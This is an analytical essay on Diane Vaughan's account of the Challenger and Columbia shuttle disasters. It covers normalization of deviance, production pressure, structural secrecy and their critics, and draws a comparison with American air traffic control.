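# Diane Vaughan on production culture and structural secrecy as organizational causes of disaster

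## The Challenger disaster and the explanation Vaughan rejected

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, including a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of the following decade working out why NASA, the United States space agency, had launched it.

Vaughan's explanation rests on three ideas. Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept departures from expected performance because no disaster has followed. The culture of production is a workplace culture in which schedule, cost and rule-following have become part of what counts as good technical judgement. Structural secrecy is the way an organization's structure, and its members' dependence on one another for information, unintentionally hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible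 for oversight. Almost everyone outside NASA in 1986 believed the launch was misconduct, but Vaughan (2015) argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the enlarged edition of a 1996 book, that it was a mistake.

### The boosters and their seals

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Each was a stack of steel segments filled with propellant. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with putty in front to keep the heat away. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and close it. The secondary ring was a backup. But the same pressure bent the joint slightly open, so the rubber had only a fraction of a second to follow the moving metal, and cold rubber is stiff and follows slowly. The Presidential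 Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of Challenger's right booster.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch. Thiokol later calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. NASA kept flying on the basis of that narrow margin. In December 1982 Marshall formally reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup, because tests had shown that the secondary ring could lose contact as the joint opened. Managers at NASA and Thiokol still counted on the secondary ring in all but the worst cases, the Presidential Commission found from their testimony.

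In January 1985, on the coldest launch to that date, with the rings at 53°F, gas blew past primary rings and blackened the grease behind them. The damage was worse on a booster from an April flight. One primary ring, in the nozzle joint, had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inch, almost twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring behind it had also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", a formal flag on a safety problem, and then waived it before every later flight. On 31 July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, warned his vice president in writing that the company could lose a flight if it did not put a team on the problem at once.

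### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall as low as 18°F overnight, which alarmed Thiokol's engineers. Liftoff was due at 9:38 the next morning. In a first telephone call, at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, the company suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon, and the participants agreed to talk again with more people and the data available.

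They set the second call for 8:15 p.m. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, explains that ground crews would start fuelling the shuttle at 12:30 a.m., and cancelling before then would spare NASA the expense of draining the tank. Thiokol's engineers needed no order to work to that deadline, which left them a few hours to prepare. They divided up the charts, some wrote the recommendation without having seen the data that colleagues were still compiling, and the group faxed the charts without going through them together.

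The call began at 8:45, half an hour late, and connected 34 people at Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida by audio only. Boisjoly argued that cold would slow the rings, and said that using a cold ring was like trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then read out the recommendation not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. The charts did not support that number well, because they included tests in which rings had held at 30°F and a flight at 75°F on which gas had leaked. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

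The managers at Marshall and Kennedy objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told Retro Report, a documentary producer, that Mulloy had asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used such words but doubted that they went out over the telephone line. Lund and Boisjoly testified that the burden of proof had reversed that evening. Thiokol usually had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but now it seemed to have to show that they would fail, and it didn't have the data to do so.

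At about 10:30 Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the Utah room, said the company had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, until each saw that he was not persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. When the call resumed at about 11, one of the four read out the case for launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and no one spoke.

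Each site had misread the others. The engineers in Utah did not know that they had supporters in Alabama and Florida, or that during the break people there had expected a cancellation. Vaughan (1997) discovered, in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, that Marshall's top decision maker had even begun a list of people to telephone to stop the launch. People in Alabama and Florida took the silence for agreement and did not know that the Utah engineers still objected. McDonald kept arguing for delay in the room at Kennedy, but neither Utah nor Alabama could hear him. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, when the air temperature was 36°F.

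### The amoral calculator account

The Presidential Commission concluded in its June 1986 report that Thiokol's managers had overridden their own engineers at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It faulted Marshall for waiving launch constraints at the expense of safety and for keeping serious problems to itself. The Commission's chairman questioned four senior NASA officials together, including the launch director, and they said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. NASA was also under schedule pressure, since it had won funding for the shuttle by promising that the shuttle would largely pay for itself.

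The press drew a simple story from these findings, which Vaughan calls the account of the amorally calculating manager. In this story, the managers knew the danger, weighed it against the schedule, broke their own rules and chose to launch. According to rumour, NASA wanted to launch that day so that the crew could be on a live link during President Reagan's State of the Union address, scheduled for that evening.

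Vaughan believed the story too, at first. She was looking for an example of organizational misconduct for a comparative study, and she expected to write one chapter about Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that it looked like "a typical case".

### What the archives held

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she came to abandon her hypothesis. The Commission had deposited more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified in public. In the thirteenth month of the project, she checked the three most controversial of the alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures. All three complied, so she started again and reconstructed every decision about the boosters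 from 1977 onwards, in the order people had made them, to see what they knew at each point. In 1992 she interviewed the five NASA managers at the centre of the affair.

Parts of the record do not fit the explanation that calculating managers ignored their engineers. The Thiokol engineers who objected on 27 January had themselves assessed the risk of the boosters for earlier flights and had repeatedly recommended that NASA accept it. One of the charts Boisjoly showed that night came unchanged from an earlier briefing, and he told the Commission that it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. The engineers were not unanimous either. Of the 15 working engineers on the call, the Commission heard only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly swore that nobody in the Utah room spoke in favour of launching. This may well be true, since he also acknowledged that some colleagues said afterwards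 that they would have supported the decision.

The evidence also counts against the supposed motive. NASA allowed no outside communication with a crew during its first 48 hours in orbit, so the crew could not have spoken with the President. Every launch also had a second window in the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F that day. Managers who privately thought the morning unsafe could have waited a few hours with little disruption, and Thiokol had itself proposed the delay at 5:45. It is therefore hard to believe that the managers thought they were gambling with seven lives, although an afternoon launch might not have been safe either, since the forecast was still below Thiokol's 53°F minimum.

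Vaughan claims that the managers obeyed every launch decision rule. Her case is good but overstated. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but a waiver at NASA was a signed record that a problem had received an extra review. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but it appeared on the charts for every other part of the shuttle too, because a 1981 procedure required it. The Commission itself granted that the formal pre-launch reviews for Challenger had followed the prescribed steps. However, it also cites a NASA requirement that launch constraints be reported to the next level of management, and this one was not. Vaughan's claim is therefore true only if a rule about reporting problems does not count as a launch decision rule.

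Vaughan's reading of Boisjoly's July memo is open to a similar doubt. The memo warned of a "catastrophe", and Vaughan points out that this was a bureaucratic category NASA applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, so managers would have passed over the word. They may have, but the memo also described Boisjoly's "honest and very real fear", which was not required bureaucratic wording. Of the participants who read her manuscript, only Boisjoly objected to its argument, saying, "You make us sound like puppets."

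### Normalization of deviance

If the managers and engineers were not knowingly gambling, they must have believed the boosters were safe enough despite years of accumulating damage. Vaughan found the same sequence in the records of launch after launch. The work group, meaning the NASA and Thiokol engineers and managers who assessed the boosters' risk, found damage it had not predicted and treated it as a sign of danger. It then analysed the damage, found a reason the joint would still hold, and recorded the risk as acceptable. A safe flight made that judgement a precedent for the next one. The 1981 decision mattered most because it accepted slight erosion in a ring that was never supposed to erode. Mulloy said much the same to Retro Report years later: "we'd been rationalizing this erosion since the second flight."

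Vaughan argues that the warnings did not break the sequence because they looked different at the time than they do in hindsight. They came one at a time, among many other problems on an experimental vehicle. She sorts them into mixed, weak and routine signals.

A mixed signal is a sign of danger followed by signs that all is well. The eroded O-ring of November 1981 is the clearest case. The engineers believed they had found and fixed the cause, and the next flight came back with its seals undamaged. Damage remained infrequent until early 1984, so for those two years the flight record seemed to support their diagnosis.

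A weak signal is one that is hard to read, or that seems to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Vaughan's example is the cold launch of January 1985. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of 19 to 20°F, which was unusually cold for Florida, and Boisjoly said there was "no scramble to get temperature data" afterwards. The signal was stronger than this response suggests. Thiokol told Marshall within weeks that low temperature had made leakage more likely, and in its bench tests that spring, a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact with the metal when the test ended after ten minutes. The work group lacked a comparison across all flights. On the eve of the launch, the managers looked only at flights with damage, which were scattered between 53 and 75°F in no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or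 below had suffered damage to the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

A routine signal is one so frequent that it no longer alarms anyone. By mid-1985 erosion appeared on nearly every flight, and the engineers thought they knew why. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint. At low pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so the engineers raised the pressure. This showed whether the rings sealed, but it also blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach them. Once the nozzle joints were tested at the highest pressure, 88 percent of flights showed damage there. Because the engineers had predicted more erosion, finding it reassured them that they understood the joint. They had an explanation even for the ring that lost 0.171 inch. They concluded that it had never been capable of sealing,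 that the earlier, lower-pressure test had missed this, and that the stronger test would catch any other ring that could not seal.

This explains how reasonable people could come to accept a little more damage each year, but not why they continued once some of them were frightened. By the autumn of 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, was telling fellow members of the seal team that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, yet the recommendations to fly continued. It also does not explain why, in more than four years, no one else stopped the flights. NASA had several safety offices, and its Flight Readiness Review existed so that other engineers could challenge each risk assessment before a launch. Many of these people knew that the rings were eroding.

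## The culture of production: how schedule and cost became part of engineering judgement

Vaughan uses the culture of production to explain why frightened engineers kept recommending flights. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that production pressure affected managers and engineers alike "at a prerational level", meaning that the schedule narrowed what people considered sensible before they began to weigh their options. She traces this to a bargain NASA's leaders struck with Congress in the 1970s.

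### The funding bargain

During the Apollo Moon programme, Congress gave NASA more or less whatever it asked for. Support faded as Apollo neared its end, partly because the Vietnam War was draining the federal budget. NASA's leaders wanted to build a reusable shuttle next, and they persuaded a reluctant Congress that it would cost the taxpayer little. They said it would work like a bus, flying many times a year, and that companies would pay NASA to carry their satellites and experiments.

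NASA's budget depended on frequent shuttle flights, but Vaughan notes that the agency never achieved the launch rate it had assumed. Every delay therefore cost NASA income and made its original promise look worse. According to Vaughan, NASA lacked time rather than money to redesign faulty parts, and it would not consider a delay unless the data clearly showed that a part seriously threatened the flight.

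After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the shuttle "operational", and President Reagan ceremonially did the same. The word meant that the test period was over and that spaceflight would now be routine and economical, but the shuttle was still coming back with damage that nobody had predicted. Once the shuttle was labeled operational, Vaughan writes, developmental testing became impossible. NASA's leaders also began to put civilians on board, which she regards as a way of managing the public's impression of the shuttle's safety.

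The Presidential Commission criticized the label too. It recommended that NASA treat the shuttle as permanently experimental and fly only as often as its resources allowed. But the Commission treated the pressure as something NASA's leaders had brought on themselves. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a chapter comparing NASA's two shuttle accidents, objects that this left out Congress and the White House, which controlled the money. Her objection is fair, although NASA's leaders had made the promise.

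### Three demands on the engineers

Vaughan thinks the engineering standards of Apollo survived at NASA, and that people struggled to meet them while also keeping to the schedule and obeying a growing number of rules. She calls these three demands the original technical culture, political accountability and bureaucratic accountability. She therefore rejects the view that NASA had replaced its safety culture with a production culture.

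The original technical culture required engineers to support any launch recommendation with rigorous quantitative analysis. They relied on hunches in the laboratory, but hunches did not count in a launch decision. This standard of proof was no doubt often a safeguard, but with the boosters it favoured flying. The work group had measurements and calculations showing that the joint would hold, but did not understand why it behaved as it did. To find out, they would have had to stop flights for a long series of tests, which they could not justify while the numbers looked good. Without those tests, an engineer who was worried about the joint could not get the numbers to support the concern.

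The rings' supposed safety margin of three was also weaker than it looked. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, recalls Richard Feynman's attack on the claim. Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and under the expected load a beam cracks a third of the way through. Feynman argued that this bridge has no safety margin because the beam was not supposed to crack, just as the rings were not supposed to erode.

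NASA's management also put the chance of losing a shuttle during launch at 1 in 100,000, which would mean launching every day for about 280 years without a fatal equipment failure. Allinson explains that the assessors began with verbal judgements and converted them into figures, so "remote" became 1 in 100,000. Feynman used past performance to estimate a chance of about 1 in 100. Management's figure suggests that NASA applied its standard of proof unevenly. It could accept a guess as quantitative when the guess favoured flying, but it gave little weight to Boisjoly's judgement about the cold because he could not put a figure on it. The 1 in 100,000 figure is not evidence that the booster engineers were careless, because it did not come from them.

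Political accountability meant answering for cost and schedule. Vaughan found that nobody had to tell the engineers that the schedule mattered. The best evidence is the deadline that Thiokol's engineers set themselves on the eve of the launch. In earlier years, schedule pressure had discouraged the work group from asking for a long halt. It also gave any new restriction serious consequences. The 53°F limit would have applied to every later flight, so Marshall's managers wanted an especially tight argument for it.

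Bureaucratic accountability meant following procedure. During Apollo, NASA had done most of the work itself, and even its senior people stayed close to the hardware. For the shuttle it relied heavily on contractors, and many of its engineers moved to desk jobs supervising them. NASA needed many rules to coordinate the contractors, and the Reagan administration imposed further paperwork on every government agency. The shuttle had some 60 million parts, and as launches became more frequent, engineers and managers worked evenings and weekends just to complete the forms.

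All this work reassured the people who did it. Having followed every procedure, they felt they had done everything they could to make the flight safe. Vaughan distinguishes their confidence from bravado. NASA's top administrators had a "can-do" attitude that took success for granted, whereas the engineers trusted their procedures but remained afraid of the machine, and the religious ones prayed before every launch.

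NASA's procedural norms also governed who could speak in engineering decisions. On the call the night before the launch, some people with useful knowledge kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently enough. Vaughan reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting further damage but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing, in keeping with those norms.

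An engineer who recommended another flight in 1985 was doing what his colleagues expected of him. He had data, he was respecting the schedule and he had completed the paperwork. Vaughan therefore calls the pattern conformity. Engineers' training encouraged it by teaching them to look for a design that is good enough rather than the best possible one, and to treat trade-offs between cost and safety as ordinary work. If Vaughan is right, the threat of punishment would have done little good, because it deters only people who think they are doing something wrong.

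Despite these pressures, NASA did sometimes delay flights. It stopped flying when it found a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, and it had cancelled many launches before Challenger. Vaughan distinguishes between clear threats, which NASA always halted flights to fix, and ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating, for which nobody would give up the time for a full hazard analysis. But an ambiguous problem may be recognized as a clear threat only after that analysis. Production pressure could therefore keep a dangerous fault in the ambiguous category without anyone deciding to ignore it.

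### Does "culture" excuse the managers?

On the night before the launch, four managers overruled the engineers who worked under them, and a reader might reasonably suspect that "culture" is a euphemism for that decision.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but objects that her argument against wrongdoing as an explanation too often rests on insisting that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". People can follow the rules and still know they are doing something dangerous. He adds that Vaughan had relatively limited access to events inside Thiokol, so the engineers there may have been more worried before January 1986 than the documents show. He also suspects that the difference in rank between the two organizations mattered, since Thiokol seems to have voiced its concern only when NASA asked,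 and NASA's managers reacted aggressively when a contractor suggested a delay.

The experience of the Thiokol insiders also supports this objection. Motherboard's *how mistakes were made* quotes McDonald as saying that refusing to sign was the smartest thing he ever did. He had worked under the same three demands as everyone else, so they did not make refusal unthinkable. The launch went ahead because other people had the authority to approve it. McDonald and Boisjoly became outcasts after they testified to the Commission, and McDonald later wrote that they had felt like lepers. This happened after the disaster, so it does not prove what engineers feared beforehand, but it suggests that those who spoke out could suffer for it. These experiences make it easy to understand Boisjoly's complaint that Vaughan made the participants sound like puppets.

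The sociologist Susan Silbey makes a more general criticism in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She reviewed the literature promoting "safety culture" and found hardly any mention of power, conflict or inequality. She argues that talk of culture often shifts responsibility onto the workers with the least authority. After an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the company named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel pointed out that the workers were tired because management relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. Silbey does not accuse Vaughan of this, and credits her with describing at length how people low in a hierarchy fail to persuade those above them.

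Allinson uses Vaughan's own evidence against her. Her book records that NASA's leaders cut spending on safety testing and ignored a 1984 warning from the agency's safety advisory panel that the shuttle was not operational. Allinson adds that NASA chose Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four on engineering. He thinks that Vaughan cannot document such decisions and then call the disaster a mistake, because the word suggests a harmless slip and masks the accountability of the people who decided. But these decisions do not show that anyone knew in January 1986 that the joint would fail. Allinson's better point, which Vaughan's argument about conformity does not address, is that nobody told the crew about the rings. The managers may have believed that the risk was acceptable, but the astronauts were taking it and had no chance to disagree.

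The two also disagree about whether the disaster was inevitable. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accident" for inevitable failures in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack. Vaughan's book classed Challenger as a normal accident, though Allinson reports that Perrow did not. Vaughan later moved away from inevitability, at least in emphasis, writing in *System Effects* that both shuttle accidents might have been prevented.

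Vaughan uses the idea of "situated action" to answer the charge that she excuses people. People choose within a social setting that shapes what seems reasonable to them, so an investigator has to reconstruct the setting to understand the choice. She cites a study by the criminologist Peter Grabosky of seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. She still writes that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm", but she worries that punishment alone leaves the next person in the job facing the same budget and deadlines. After Challenger, the managers responsible moved to other posts or retired early, and schedule pressure had returned before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003.

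She also places much of the responsibility on the NASA leaders, members of Congress and White House officials who made the funding bargain. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the second disaster, took the same view. Vaughan quotes its report: "Leaders create culture. It is their responsibility to change it." She worked on the board's staff, so its agreement is not independent support.

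This reply answers the charge that she excuses the powerful well, but it is less convincing about the half hour in Utah. The culture of production can explain why the engineers' argument looked weak to Mason and Lund, but the managers' opinion prevailed because they had the authority to decide. Vaughan herself later faulted the Commission for not mentioning managers' power over engineers. Her original account relies too heavily on culture to explain a decision that also depended on rank.

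### Air traffic control

Vaughan tested whether scarce money and tight deadlines are enough to cause disasters by studying American air traffic control, which works under both. She sat with controllers as they worked at four facilities in the Boston area, mostly between 2000 and 2002 and again in 2017. Their official task is to move aircraft both safely and quickly, and Congress has chronically underfunded them. By the late 1970s they were working overtime on old and faulty equipment. They went on strike in 1981, and President Reagan fired the strikers, which left the system in crisis. Vaughan nevertheless concludes that air traffic control stayed mostly safe, while NASA lost two shuttles.

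Vaughan gives much of the credit to the way controllers settle disagreements. A controller who cannot take another aircraft answers "unable", and the colleague who offered it has to hold the plane and find another solution. Controllers also argue openly with their managers, and unlike NASA's engineers they have a union. In the 1990s, after several public failures with new technology, the Clinton administration gave controllers a legal right to help design and introduce new equipment and working arrangements.

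Vaughan's main example is a radar centre that opened in 2004 and combined controllers from Boston with others from Manchester, New Hampshire. The controllers were used to working elbow to elbow in small dark rooms, and in the large bright hall they could not hear one another. Supervisors sat inside a ring of desks with only three openings and could not reach controllers quickly. The Manchester controllers received Boston salaries before they could handle Boston's more difficult airspace, which caused resentment, and the first two to train for it failed. Managers, union representatives and controllers from both groups then redesigned the arrangement together. They split the ring into two smaller circles with four exits each, redivided the airspace and tied pay to each controller's skill level. The centre became a model for later mergers.

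The comparison supports the modest conclusion that underfunding and deadlines do not by themselves produce catastrophe, but it cannot show which difference protected air traffic control. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, whereas airliners are standardized. Controllers all do the same kind of work and see problems while the planes are moving, but the booster engineers had to wait for the hardware to come back. Any of these differences might matter more than the legal right to be consulted. Controllers were informally adapting rules to local conditions before the 1990s, so that right cannot be the whole explanation.

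Vaughan chose air traffic control because it was mostly safe, and a comparison with one success cannot show how often organizations with equally open discussion have failed. The Boston example is better evidence because particular repairs can be traced to the controllers' objections, although it does not show that those repairs prevented an accident. Her contrast with NASA has also become less clear-cut since she drew it, because in January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided in controlled airspace near Washington, killing 67 people.

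## Structural secrecy: how layers of organization hid the danger

NASA employed many people to question the booster engineers, but none of them stopped the flights. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, meaning that "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". Information dependence arises when people who must judge a risk can learn about it only from those who assessed it.

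The idea is older than the Challenger disaster. Vaughan (1983), in *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, studied a drugstore chain that had double-billed Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. The company took half a million dollars that it believed it was owed. She built a theory from the case: competition pushes organizations towards breaking the law, their structure gives employees the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them. When she studied NASA, she came to think that structure could hide a danger even when nobody was trying to hide wrongdoing.

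Much of this secrecy arises in any large organization. People in one department cannot see what another is doing, and specialists write in terms that outsiders struggle to follow. Vaughan adds that rules meant to spread information can backfire, because people who receive all the reports do not have time to read them. They read summaries instead, which omit some of the information.

The Presidential Commission suspected that middle managers had kept bad news from their superiors. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew the seals were being damaged, but senior people didn't grasp how serious the damage was. She is mostly right, since the work group reported the erosion in its launch reviews. But structure does little to excuse Marshall's failure to tell the next level of management about the 1985 launch constraint.

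### The Flight Readiness Review

Every launch had to pass the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings in four tiers that began a month or two before liftoff. Thiokol's engineers first took their assessment of the boosters to Marshall, where they went through the test data with the project manager and NASA's engineers and ran more tests until they agreed. A later meeting at Marshall, chaired by the centre's director, drew about 150 people. In the top tier, NASA's senior administrators considered the boosters together with the rest of the shuttle.

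*The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, a page of excerpts from Vaughan's book, lists the methods NASA used in these meetings to bring out unfavourable information. Specialists from elsewhere in the agency attended, projects competed with one another, and reviewers could issue "action items" that the engineers had to resolve. Each tier also had to certify the result, so that everyone shared responsibility for it.

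The reviewers worked from the engineers' own analysis. They had not handled the hardware, and the shuttle had far too many parts for anyone to study the paperwork on each, so they relied on oral briefings and could challenge only what a presenter showed them. They might catch an error in a calculation, but they could not easily catch a faulty assumption behind all the calculations, which for the boosters was that the secondary ring would hold if the primary ring failed. A U.S. House committee later concluded that the reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that the project's managers had already accepted.

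Reviewers helped the case for flying even when they found small faults, because the engineers fixed these before the next meeting. Vaughan points out that each new audience therefore saw the same conclusion with more data to support it. Reviews often ran long while engineers dealt with action items, but reviewers rarely found a technical problem that delayed a launch.

The briefings also got shorter at higher levels of review. At the lowest level, people could argue for a whole day over thick packages of charts. Vaughan found that by the top review, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the ambiguities and contradictory data. Before 1986, working engineers attended only the lower-level meetings, so the people best able to say what was missing were absent from the higher ones.

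The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated NASA's second shuttle disaster, concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that shared certification, in which every responsible person signed, had in effect made nobody accountable. The board also thought that the need for consensus at each tier had filtered out awareness of risk. This seems plausible, because a reviewer who knows that dozens of colleagues have signed has less reason to hold out alone.

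Vaughan noticed that the Presidential Commission had suffered from structural secrecy too. It had three months to report, so its members relied on briefings from staff investigators and searched the archive by keyword, which cut documents off from their context. The comparison is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the concept. If structural secrecy exists in every large organization, it cannot by itself explain why NASA lost a shuttle. The explanation must include something NASA lacked, and the obvious candidate is a group outside the project with the means to check its engineering.

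### The safety bodies

NASA's internal safety staff should have provided an independent check, but they depended on the agency for their funding and authority. NASA cut their numbers while the flight rate was rising and left more of the safety work to contractors. The remaining staff could not run their own tests, so they could not produce evidence against assessments they doubted. On the night before the Challenger launch, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about whether to launch.

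The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body, did not depend on NASA in this way, but it inspected the agency only at long intervals. Vaughan found that its members heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious, and the engineers had classed the seals as an acceptable risk.

Structural secrecy cannot explain why NASA's leaders ignored the panel's warning that the shuttle was not operational, because they had received it. Overseers need the power to make an organization act as well as access to its information.

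### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan (2006) recounts in *NASA Revisited* that the technical cause was a large piece of insulating foam, which came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and breached the left wing, hitting it at roughly 500 miles per hour. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, hot gas entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

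Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight. NASA had always expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so its engineers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece damaged part of a booster. Managers classed the incident as less serious than earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank, and twice postponed the deadline for corrective action, eventually to a date after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of memos raising concerns about foam like those Boisjoly and his colleagues had written about the seals, and in this respect normalization had gone further than before Challenger.

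This time, though, some engineers were alarmed the day after launch, as soon as they saw the film of the strike. Groups at several NASA centres began working on the problem without waiting for instructions. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled a request from engineers at Kennedy and apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". They told the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, but did not explain how. The team could hardly prove that the wing was badly damaged without the pictures.

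It had to rely instead on Crater, a computer model that Boeing's engineers used to estimate the damage. The impact was 400 times outside the model's validated limits, and NASA's own staff did not know the model well enough to judge the results.

The doubts then disappeared in stages. The demoralized team left a slide about the need for better pictures out of its presentation. It did report that the Crater analysis was incomplete and uncertain, but the headings and layout of the main slide emphasized what managers already believed. The manager who received the presentation thought the analysis was rigorous, and left out the uncertainties in an informal oral summary to the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge of the flight. When the group's chair, Linda Ham, asked whether anyone had anything else to say, the Debris Assessment Team's engineers kept quiet, much as Thiokol's engineers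 had after their caucus. Safety representatives attended the meetings at all three levels, listened and agreed. NASA told the crew that the strike was not a problem.

This is a clearer example of structural secrecy than anything in the Challenger record, because the investigators could identify where information was lost. The refusal to take pictures fits the concept less well, because managers with the authority to act knew that the engineers wanted pictures. Vaughan reports that they turned down some requests because the engineers had bypassed the reporting hierarchy, and others because taking pictures would take time and delay the next launch, and because they believed nothing could be done about any damage. Ham was due to manage launch integration for that next flight, which gave her a direct interest in the schedule.

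Rank also affected whose opinion counted. A tile specialist with an office in the prestigious Shuttle Program persuaded senior managers that the strike was harmless, although he lacked the expertise to assess the material on the wing's leading edge. Engineers at NASA's Langley centre, outside the programme, had exchanged worried emails but did not take their concerns to its management. They later explained that people "need to stick to their expertise".

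A different style of meeting may not have helped. The call before the Challenger launch followed the strict format of a readiness review, whereas the Columbia discussions were loose and spread across several centres. In both cases the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and they failed to do so with the data they had.

### Why the reforms after 1986 did not hold

The Presidential Commission had found that the safety staff were too weak and recommended a headquarters safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority. Each NASA centre kept its own safety organization, which reported to the centre's director and drew its money from the activities it was supposed to check.

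Other reforms were real but did not last. NASA opened every tier of the Flight Readiness Review to working engineers, brought astronauts into management, began tracking anomalies over time and hired more safety staff. Then Congress and the White House cut NASA's budget, and in the 1990s a new administrator, Daniel Goldin, adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". NASA reduced the safety staff again and handed more of their work to contractors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one person holding at least three safety posts at once. Schedule pressure also returned, because managers had set a launch date of February 2004 for a section of the International Space Station, and employees were working evenings and weekends to meet it.

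The reforms also made people inside NASA more confident. They knew how much the agency had changed since 1986, and it had flown 87 missions without a major accident. After Vaughan testified to the board in April 2003, a NASA official who had overseen the reforms telephoned her and spent two hours denying that the two disasters had anything in common. He later admitted he had been wrong. The loss of Columbia does not prove that the reforms were useless, because any accidents they prevented would have left no trace.

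The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority that would have the final word on technical matters, get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also repeated the Commission's call for a headquarters safety office with real authority and its own resources. These proposals suit the problem, since an engineer in the new authority could insist on a test without having to find time for it in a launch schedule. But the authority would still have needed information from the people closest to the hardware. Separate funding would reduce this dependence only if it paid for independent tests.

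NASA found the proposals hard to carry out. Hearing that the board would recommend a safety centre, it began designing one before the details were available, and discovered when the report came out that it had built something different from what the board recommended. Vaughan noted in about 2005 that NASA was still working on the authority. It rushed even more to change its culture. On 16 December 2003 it invited bids for a three-year project, with proposals due on 6 January, and it wanted data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan found it ironic that an order to reduce production pressure had increased it. The winning contractor trained managers to listen and encouraged engineers to speak up. She thought this left budgets, schedules and the distribution of power unchanged.

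### Vaughan's part in the investigation

Vaughan helped to write the official account of the Columbia accident, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident and passed her ideas on to his colleagues. By the time she joined the staff that summer, draft chapters already used her terms. She proposed the outline that gave three social causes equal weight, and she wrote the chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger. Gehman had told her that history was "a scene setter, not a cause", but her draft changed his mind, and the chapter appeared as "History as Cause".

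The board gathered its own evidence, some of which could have counted against Vaughan's theory. Besides examples of normalization, its investigators examined technical problems from the same period that NASA had stopped flights to fix. Vaughan testified that nothing yet showed production pressure directly affecting the decisions about Columbia, but an investigator in the field later found that evidence. However, the people who interpreted the evidence had already adopted her framework, so their agreement is not an independent test of it.

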